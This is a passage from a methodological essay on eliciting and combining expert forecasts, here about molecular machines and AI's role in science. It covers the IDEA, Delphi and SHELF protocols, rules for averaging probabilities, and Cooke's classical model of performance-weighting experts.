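Because all five repeats failed, the scores mostly measure pessimism. A person who knew no biology and answered 10% every time would have scored 0.01, and if all five had succeeded, the ranking would have been reversed. The study is good evidence that cancer researchers were too optimistic about these repeats, but weak evidence about which researchers can tell a reliable result from an unreliable one.

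Scientists who run clinical trials have a similar problem. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* finds them too hopeful about their own trials. They forecast whether the trial would meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and close on time, and the analysis includes 104 trials with known outcomes on all three. Forecasting whether a trial will close on time is much like forecasting how long a chemistry experiment will take. The chemist who will run the experiment knows best what could go wrong, but a colleague may estimate the time better.

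### Interests, briefing and practice

Scientists can be too hopeful about their own topic even with no money at stake, but money could make it worse. A chemist on the molecular machine panel may hold a patent or shares in a start-up, and an AI researcher may own stock in the company whose models are under discussion. A well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Excluding all of them would leave few people with experience of placing atoms, so it's more practical to record each person's interests before the first question and publish them with the results. The analyst can then recalculate without the start-up founders, and should tell readers if, for example, the estimate for the experiments rises from three years to six.

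Bench scientists also need to know what current AI can do, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. When LEAP's panelists made their first forecasts in 2025, they read in the survey that the best model solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, a member of the panel, also forecast too little progress, and attributes this partly to treating a move from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two percentage points. On a curve that rises exponentially at first, that move is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

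A briefing should show the last two years of progress as well as the latest result. Better still, each chemist could spend an afternoon giving a current model problems from their own laboratory, ideally ones they have solved but not published. They will see failures that a company's demonstration would leave out, and perhaps some successes they didn't expect. The analyst must then explain that the question assumes a different, stronger AI, or the chemists will answer about the model they have just used.

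As their last preparation, the chemists practise giving probabilities on questions from their own field and see the answers straight afterwards, so that they notice if their ranges are too narrow. The link between statistical knowledge and accuracy is a reason to try such training, though people who already know statistics may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Experts against superforecasters

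If specialists are overconfident and eminence hardly matters, perhaps the analyst should ask people who are good at forecasting. The usual candidates are superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They answered 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some of them about whether humanity would survive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to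 persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much.

By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, while educated members of the public did far worse. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the two groups.

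Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI milestones, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

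On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their AI forecasts don't necessarily show that they understood the technology better.

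Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so we also can't use these scores to tell who is right about the end of the century.

### A science survey without bench scientists

The second survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about AI in science. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers in August and September 2025 from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in the AI industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Some of the experts may have worked in a laboratory, but there was no separate category for laboratory scientists, so the results cannot show what chemists or biologists as a group believe.

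| Median expert forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 4% | 7% | 12% |

The experts also expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to mention modern AI methods in their abstracts by 2030, up from about 3% in 2022.

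A bench scientist might have helped with the drug forecast. Superforecasters put AI's share of sales in 2040 at 45%, while the experts put it at 25%. According to the survey's background notes, a successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years from its first human trial to approval. At that pace, a drug approved at the start of 2040 would have to enter trials by the middle of 2029. The gap between the two forecasts therefore depends partly on how much AI can shorten the trials, which a pharmacologist could assess phase by phase.

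The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI's system solved one by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes up to 10,000 AI agents working for about 88 hours, followed by a computer check of the proof. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) notes that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, was announced on 20 November.

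Even so, the survey question's wording could make it resolve as "no" for 2027, although the mathematics is already done. The question requires a report from the Clay institute that a solution exists. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Several panelists had pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If it waits that long to confirm a solution, the 2027 deadline will pass first. A panelist who said 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.81 if the institute confirms in time.

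Later waves have covered the future of AI research, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and when AI will out-forecast superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the answers to the second question sound more bullish than they were, and it recommends reading the full report.

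### Could forecasters replace the scientists?

There is a good case for asking superforecasters, who matched the specialists in 2022. They also take the work seriously. On LEAP's surveys, they spent a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for the experts, and were nearly three times as likely to write more than 200 words explaining a forecast. They also tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, which might have helped the cancer researchers.

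The Millennium Prize question shows where base rates fail. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or about 4% a year. The chance that anyone would solve another within a given number of years is then:

chance = 1 − 0.96^years

From September 2025, this rate gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's first two answers were almost the same, 10% and 20%, although the question was about AI and the record consists of one human. The rate was not useful, because the way people solve such problems changed.

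Knowing the subject did not guarantee a good forecast either. One panelist whom LEAP describes as a domain expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind "at all". The panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving Navier–Stokes, which was the right problem but the wrong company. Todd finds that superforecasters, like the general public, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason not to rely on superforecasters alone to forecast it.

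The tie in 2022 also came from a tournament in which superforecasters could question specialists for months, so it doesn't show how superforecasters would do without specialists. For the 1,000-atom machine, a forecaster might ask how often laboratories meet their announced milestones, but only a chemist can say whether this milestone is more like building a better microscope or developing a new kind of chemistry. The chemist can also name the step that will probably fail and explain why, which is useful even if the predicted date is wrong, because someone can work on that step.

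A mixed panel can divide the work accordingly. The scientists first write down the obstacles, how long each might take and what would change their minds. The forecasters read this, look for base rates and challenge estimates that seem too neat, and then everyone gives a private probability. Discussion helped in Burgman's workshops, where people could clarify a question or bring in new data, but almost nobody changed their mind when the tournament's participants argued over human survival. The group should therefore discuss single steps, such as whether a tip can place 1,000 atoms before it wears out. The analyst should publish the two groups' answers separately as well as together, because if the chemists say 5% and the forecasters 25%, readers will learn more from that gap than from a combined 15%.

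## Getting numbers from each expert and combining them

Suppose the panel has agreed on the test for the 1,000-atom machine and on the AI it should assume. The analyst now wants each member to estimate the number of years until a laboratory passes the test, assuming one ever does. Each chemist has to express what they know as numbers, and someone then has to combine these sets of numbers into a result that readers can use.

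### Four questions about the years

The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, have each expert answer four questions about a quantity, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
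3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

One chemist answers 5 years, 40 years, 15 years and 60%.

Asking for the lowest value first makes the chemist think about how the work could go unusually well. If the best guess came first, the chemist might anchor on it and just add and subtract a few years. Asking for the highest value makes the chemist think about how the work could go unusually badly, which is useful with someone who hopes to see the machine built. The chemist has then considered both cases before giving a best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage uninformative answers such as "between zero and a thousand years". The confidence question is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting the chemist say how likely the range is to contain the truth, rather than requiring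 a 90% range. The scale starts at 50% because a lower answer would mean that the truth probably lies outside the range, which Hemming and colleagues find experts rarely believe.

The protocol doesn't define "best guess", which experts could take to mean either the most likely number of years or the median. A chemist who thinks 15 years is most likely, but sees many possible delays, might put the median at 20. The analyst can avoid the confusion by asking for the date by which the machine has a 50% chance of being built.

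For the probability of a single event, such as a laboratory passing the test by the end of 2035, IDEA uses only the first three questions, because the fourth would ask for a probability about a probability. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend using only the best guess in later calculations. The outcome of a single event can't show whether "between 10% and 30%" was the right range for its probability.

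The analyst could instead divide the future into periods and ask for the probability of each, but people tend to spread probability evenly over the boxes they are shown. In an exercise in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, people judged how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group saw a single box for fewer than 60 medals and gave it 7.7% on average. Another group saw that range split into two boxes and gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but an analyst who offers five boxes before 2040 and one after should expect the split to push estimates earlier.

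Background figures can also anchor experts' estimates, so Hemming and colleagues withhold them until the experts have given their first answers. The question about the molecular machine has to describe the assumed AI, but experts don't need to see other people's forecasts until after they first answer.

### From 60% to 90%

Another chemist might attach 80% confidence to a range, and the two ranges would then not be comparable. IDEA stretches or shrinks each one to a common level:

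new low = best − (best − low) × (target / stated)

new high = best + (high − best) × (target / stated)

For the first chemist, going from 60% to 90% multiplies each distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5:

15 − 10 × 1.5 = 0 years

15 + 25 × 1.5 = 52.5 years

If the chemist's remaining doubt is split evenly between the two ends, a low end of zero implies a 5% chance that the machine already exists, although the chemist thought anything under five years implausible. This happens because the formula stretches the range linearly, even into the past. At 95%, the low end would be minus 0.8 years, or about ten months ago. Hemming and colleagues cut such values off at the nearest possible one, but this only hides the problem.

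Stretching the ratios avoids this. The best guess of 15 years is three times the low value, so the new low is 15 divided by 3^1.5, or 2.9 years. The same calculation puts the new high at 65 years. Both methods are consistent with the chemist's four answers, yet their highs differ by almost 13 years. The straight-line method may also widen the range too little. If the chemist's beliefs followed a bell curve, widening the range from 60% to 90% confidence would take a factor of nearly 2 rather than 1.5.

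Hemming and colleagues defend the formula as a quick way to put everyone's ranges on one graph for discussion. In their experience, fitted curves make little difference to the graph, and experts can correct a stretched range in the second round. That is reasonable if someone asks the chemist whether the 0 and the 52.5 look right, but much less reasonable if those numbers go straight into a model.

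### Do the questions work?

People give better ranges when they think about each end separately. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern describes a study that asked people for ranges they were 80% sure contained the truth. The ranges contained it 39% of the time when people gave both ends in one answer, and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question about each end. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, explain that separate questions make people search their knowledge more than once, a little as if a second person had answered.

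Some evidence also supports letting experts choose their own confidence level. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared the four questions with a format that fixes the level in advance. Its three studies each had between 21 and 34 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. After rescaling to 80% confidence, the ranges from the four questions contained the truth 68% of the time. The improvement over the fixed format was 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04, which is almost no effect, to 1.18, which is a very large one.

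Even 68% is good by the usual standard. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. They asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and the university, and each group was about as overconfident on its own subject as on the other's. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but missed it about as often, so they must also have been narrower. The experts seem to have used their extra knowledge to be more precise.

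There is weaker support for asking the questions in a particular order. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with 550 members of the public, who estimated figures such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head. The researchers randomly assigned each person to give the best guess before or after the range. The order made no statistically significant difference to the best guesses in eight of nine comparisons, and it did not affect the width or calibration of the ranges.

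But in all nine comparisons, the average error was smaller when the best guess came last. The overall gain was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points on errors of about 21 points, which looks small. The experiments may understate it, because people who gave the best guess first soon learned that a range would follow and could think about it in advance. Asking for the range first takes no extra work, so analysts may as well do it, but they shouldn't count on it to correct a chemist's best guess.

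Mandel and colleagues mention an earlier finding that may explain why the confidence question helps. People's 90% ranges were too narrow and their 50% ranges too wide, but their 70% ranges were about right. Participants in the three experiments could choose any level from 50% up, and they chose about 74% on average, so the question seems to let people answer near the level where they judge best. Rescaling then moves their ranges away from that level, and the 80% ranges in these experiments contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time.

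### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Suppose five chemists give best guesses of 12, 15, 15, 20 and 60 years. The one who said 60 should revise that guess if they misread the question and assumed that the machine must also copy itself. But if they are the only one who knows how fast a microscope tip wears out, the other four should revise theirs.

In a Delphi study, the five experts never meet. They send in their answers, receive a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own, usually over several rounds. Some studies stop when the group reaches consensus, but researchers have defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids having to define consensus by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

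Anonymity lets a junior chemist keep disagreeing with a professor. But if the summary contains only numbers, the chemist who said 60 may just move towards the other four answers, as some of RAND's bomb experts may have done. Written reasons help, although nobody can ask the author what they meant. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) mentions a Delphi study of probability distributions that had long delays, possibly because the experts could not clear up misunderstandings with each other or with the organisers.

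IDEA also starts with private answers. The chemists may consult anyone except each other. The analyst then corrects obvious slips, such as "2041" in a box meant for a number of years, and sends everyone a graph of all the ranges, labelled by codename. Next, the chemists talk in a room, by phone or by email. A facilitator points out the largest differences and asks what could make the number so high or so low. The group should then find out whether the estimate of 60 years is based on worn tips or on a misreading. Everyone then gives a second private answer, and the analyst combines these mathematically. People who defend an estimate in discussion may reveal that it is theirs, so IDEA is less anonymous than Delphi, but nobody has to announce a change of mind or agree with anyone.

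IDEA is fairly quick. Once the questions are ready, Hemming and colleagues allow two to six weeks for a group of 10 to 20 people to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. Preparing the questions can take two weeks to four months.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) begins in much the same way, with private judgments followed by a discussion, usually face to face. The group must then settle on a single distribution. Researchers have used SHELF to estimate how long people with multiple myeloma survive after a cell therapy, beyond the period the available study covered.

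If the five chemists cannot agree, the facilitator asks how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. The four who said 20 years or less can keep their own opinions and still accept that such an observer would take worn tips seriously, perhaps by giving a 15% chance to more than 40 years. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane, in later descriptions of SHELF the opinions are averaged if the group still can't agree.

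The imaginary observer helps answer a question that *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* raises about every combined distribution: whose beliefs does it represent? An average of five people's beliefs may match none of them, and a group that has merely compromised may have no shared belief at all. A rational observer could at least hold the beliefs that SHELF produces. But SHELF leaves the final answer open to the same social pressures as a consensus committee's text.

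### Does discussion make people more accurate?

In 1968, RAND ran ten experiments in which students in Los Angeles gave about 13,000 answers to almanac-style factual questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not. A review of the research, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), reports that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Compared with simply combining people's separate answers, Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

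IDEA's developers suspect that the trouble comes from the pressure to agree and from having to answer in public, and IDEA tries to remove both. They tested the protocol in the US tournament that also produced the first superforecasters. Over four years, 150 people answered questions about world events in groups of about ten. Hanea, McBride and colleagues found that most people who changed their minds after the discussion moved towards what happened. People who posted more comments and sources were also more accurate.

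This agrees with the improvement in Burgman's workshops, but it doesn't prove that discussion was the cause. No comparison group answered twice without talking, so some people may have improved just by thinking again. Good forecasters may also simply talk more. Participants gave narrower ranges after discussion, but people with narrow ranges were not reliably more accurate, so the added confidence doesn't necessarily mean they had learned anything.

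Discussion can help experts improve their estimates. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Everyone except a participant codenamed LouLou gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but LouLou's was so high that the average came to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The analyst could have got most of this improvement without discussion by using the median of the original answers, which was no higher than 0.50. But the median would have been just as low if LouLou had been the only one who was right, whereas a discussion gives the others a chance to hear LouLou's reasons.

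There is less evidence for SHELF's final step. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite a 2020 study in which three experts' agreed judgment was better than their individual first estimates. They know of no experiment large enough to compare SHELF and IDEA properly. For a study of molecular machines, IDEA seems the safer default, because its private second answers show who changed their mind and by how much. SHELF has an advantage when a decision requires one distribution that the panel would defend.

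### Averaging ranges

The simplest way to combine several ranges is to average the low ends and average the high ends. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show that this can work very badly. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averages give 5 to 6. Neither expert expects the truth to be there, and the combined range is as narrow as it would be if they had agreed.

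Averaging the distributions keeps both views. For each possible value, the analyst averages the probabilities the experts give it. The combined 90% range runs from about 0 to about 11, with half the probability near each end and at most 5% between 1 and 10. The method also gives sensible answers about dates. If one chemist gives a 70% chance of a machine by 2035 and another gives 10%, the combined probability is 40%.

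How the experts' answers are combined matters even to someone who wants only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. The average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of their averaged distributions. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced the error further. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200. Part of the gain probably comes from limiting the influence of extreme answers, which taking the median of the experts' best guesses would also do.

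Averaging the ends also doesn't correct overconfidence. Park and Budescu describe a test in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for financial quantities. Even in groups of 20, the averaged ranges missed the true value too often. Averaging the distributions helped considerably. In large groups, ranges from the lowest low to the highest high almost always contained the true value, but they were too wide. Park and Budescu prefer a compromise that runs from the lower quartile of the low ends to the upper quartile of the high ends, so that a few extreme answers don't determine the range.

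Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the ends for now, because it is fast, participants understand it and it doesn't require fitting a curve. They cite a 2013 study in which it did as well as more complex methods, but acknowledge that later work on 73 elicitations found it performed poorly.

Averaging experts' ranges does little harm when they share a picture of the problem and differ by small errors, as when two chemists give 8 to 20 years and 10 to 24 years and the analyst reports 9 to 22. But if one thinks the only obstacle is design, which AI will soon solve, and the other thinks it is tip wear, which AI cannot help solve faster, the averaged range reflects a view that neither holds. Averaging their distributions is safer in that case, but the analyst must first turn each chemist's few numbers into a full probability curve, as is done in some models of cyber risk. The shape of that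 curve is an added assumption, and it matters most in the tails.

### One in a thousand and one in ten

For rare events, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of expert. Suppose one chemist gives a 0.1% chance that a laboratory will pass the test within two years, and another gives 10%. The ordinary mean is about 5%. The other common rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the two chemists' odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability:

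√(0.001/0.999 × 0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1%

This is the geometric mean of the odds, and it is only a fifth of the ordinary mean.

The ordinary mean is right if the chemists hold rival theories, exactly one of which is correct, and the analyst has no idea which. The true figure is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, so the overall probability is about 5%. The geometric mean suits chemists who share a theory but misjudge the size of small numbers. If one chemist's figure is ten times too high and the other's is ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels the errors.

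With the arithmetic mean, the result also depends on whether the analyst combines the answers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is five times as likely if the machine is coming within two years as if it isn't. Each chemist should multiply their odds by five, which raises 0.1% to 0.5% and 10% to 36%. The mean of the updated answers is 18%. If the analyst instead averages the original answers to get 5% and then updates that, the result is 21%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 5% in either order.

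On the other hand, the geometric mean fails when an event can happen in two ways. Two chemists might consider two separate routes to the machine, only one of which can get there first. One gives the routes probabilities of 1% and 9%, and the other gives them 9% and 1%, so both put the total at 10%. The geometric mean is about 3% for each route, which makes the total only 6%. The ordinary mean is 5% for each route, which gives the correct total. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* cites a 1985 result that no fixed rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once, so analysts have to choose between them.

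The analyst also needs to consider how much influence one expert should have. If nine chemists say 0.1% and one says 10%, the ordinary mean is 1.1%, mostly because of one person, and the geometric mean is 0.16%. But with the geometric mean, a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. Because the two rules can give such different results, the analyst should choose one and write down the reason before seeing any answers, so that a sponsor can't get a more frightening or reassuring number by changing the formula.

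Whichever rule the analyst chooses, the average hides information that readers need. Two chemists who both say 5% have almost the same mean as the pair who say 0.1% and 10%. But at least one of the second pair must be badly wrong, and an experiment on tip wear could be worth paying for because it might show which one. When both say 5%, no such experiment stands out. Hemming and colleagues therefore publish every expert's second answer, with its range, beside the group's result. Hanea, Hemming and Nane note Morgan's argument that when schools of thought diverge widely, it can be better to show decision makers the separate estimates than to combine them. A ministry that would start preparing at a 2% chance would act on the second pair's ordinary mean but not on their geometric mean. If it sees the two original answers, it can ask the chemists why they differ before it decides.

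## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An average gives every chemist the same influence, even one whose ranges usually miss the true value. In 1988, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues proposed adding calibration questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the analyst knows or soon will. Experts who score well on these get more influence over the questions that nobody can answer yet. The method is called the classical model because its scoring resembles a classical statistical test.

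### Four bins

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every calibration question. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in these proportions:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N questions, the analyst works out the share s of true values that fell into each bin, and measures how far these shares are from p:

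I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s / p)

This is the relative information, I, which is zero if the shares match p exactly and grows as they differ more. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large a mismatch luck can produce. The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, calculated as the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's 2N × I.

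Suppose a chemist answers ten questions, and the shares are (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2):

I = 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.311

2N × I = 20 × 0.311 = 6.22

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.22 about 10% of the time, so the chemist scores 0.10. A colleague with shares of (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) has an I of 1.363, which makes 2N × I about 27.3 and the score about 0.000005. The colleague's ranges missed the true value eight times and the chemist's missed it four times, but the colleague's score is about 20,000 times lower.

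Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin. The maximum is 0.83 (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). An expert reaches it with one true value in each outer bin and four in each inner bin. A chemist whose 90% ranges contain all ten true values, five above the chemist's medians and five below, scores only 0.55, because 90% ranges should miss about once in ten.

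### Narrow ranges and the final weight

Experts could score well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores how informative they are. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of this range that each bin takes up, then:

information = Σ p ln(p / r)

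The expert's information score is the average over all the calibration questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, which span half the width, score twice as much, about 1.1. Hanea and Nane show that a wide span can also score well. Their example, with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75, scores about the same as 40, 50 and 60 because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

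The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if accuracy is below a cut-off:

weight = accuracy × information, if accuracy ≥ cut-off

weight = 0, if accuracy < cut-off

Finally, the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table adds a chemist with the best possible accuracy to the two above. The information scores are made up, and no cut-off is applied yet.

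| True values in the four bins | Accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 3.0 | 0.000015 | 0.002% |

Suppose these chemists' distributions imply a 10%, 20% and 90% chance of a molecular machine within ten years, in the order of the table. Equal weights would give 40%, but performance weights give about 12%. The third chemist's narrow ranges hardly raise that chemist's weight, because information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

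To set the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, combines the experts who remain, and scores each combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off that gives the best-scoring combination. In this example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would give the first chemist all the weight. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain that the cut-off is needed so that experts who answer many questions can expect the highest weight only if they state what they really believe. Their reply to clients who dislike giving an expert zero weight is that the other experts have already contributed what that person knows.

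### Does weighting help?

The weighted combination has an unfair advantage if the analyst tests it on the same questions that set the weights. In each of their 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues therefore used about 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when eight of ten questions set the weights.

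Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this one-sided would be less than one in five million. But the gain came entirely from narrower distributions. The average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

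In Cooke and colleagues' results, performance weights reduced prediction error by about 39% compared with the simple average of the experts' medians. They report the reduction as 65% because the simple average's error was typically 1.65 times as large. Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights reduced error by about 32% from the same baseline, which they report as 46%. Performance weights therefore reduced error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and that figure comes from the same questions used to set the weights.

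A separate analysis supports a modest gain on new questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes 75 million out-of-sample predictions that Justin Eggstaff and colleagues generated by splitting older studies in every possible way. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of them. These predictions reuse the same few thousand answers many times, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

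*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons used the model's own score and tested it on the same questions that set the weights. Splitting the questions avoids that reuse, but the 42 wins still depend on the model's score, which multiplies accuracy by information. Those averages show no gain for a decision maker who cares only about accuracy.

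### Are some experts just lucky?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For each question, they dealt the real experts' answers at random to the same number of imaginary experts, so an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences between real experts were only luck, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones.

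Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By luck alone, two or three of the real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

This is strong evidence that the differences are real, but not that they all reflect skill. In one of the older studies, on how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equally weighted panel's median. An expert who tended to guess high, perhaps because of one correct assumption, would have looked skilled across the questions. The shuffling test can't distinguish this expert from one who judged 14 separate things well.

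### Ten questions are not many

With ten questions, small changes can have a large effect on the score. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who give identical ranges and differ only in that the first expert's medians exactly match the true values on four questions. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the model puts a true value that equals the median in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and would treat any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights depend on these scores, so the first expert would get less than half the weight of the second.

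The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation for ten questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 in a workshop of a day or more. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) proposes an accuracy test that doesn't need the approximation. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five accuracy tests to 6,864 estimates from 49 classical-model studies and found that the tests behaved differently.

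An expert's weight can therefore vary widely with the choice of calibration questions. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The choice of which three questions to leave out could decide whether one person determined the result or had no influence on it. The researchers accept that their tests support the method in general but cannot validate the weights in any one study.

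In a study labelled San Diego, which Colson and Cooke included in their 2017 analysis, the weighted combination of experts' answers scored 0.61 on the questions used to set the weights, and the equally weighted one scored 0.36. But on new questions, equal weights did better no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest testing the weights on new questions in every study and considering equal weights if the advantage disappears.

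### Studies that found little gain

Robert Clemen first tested whether the weights would work on new questions by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights on the others and checking them on the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

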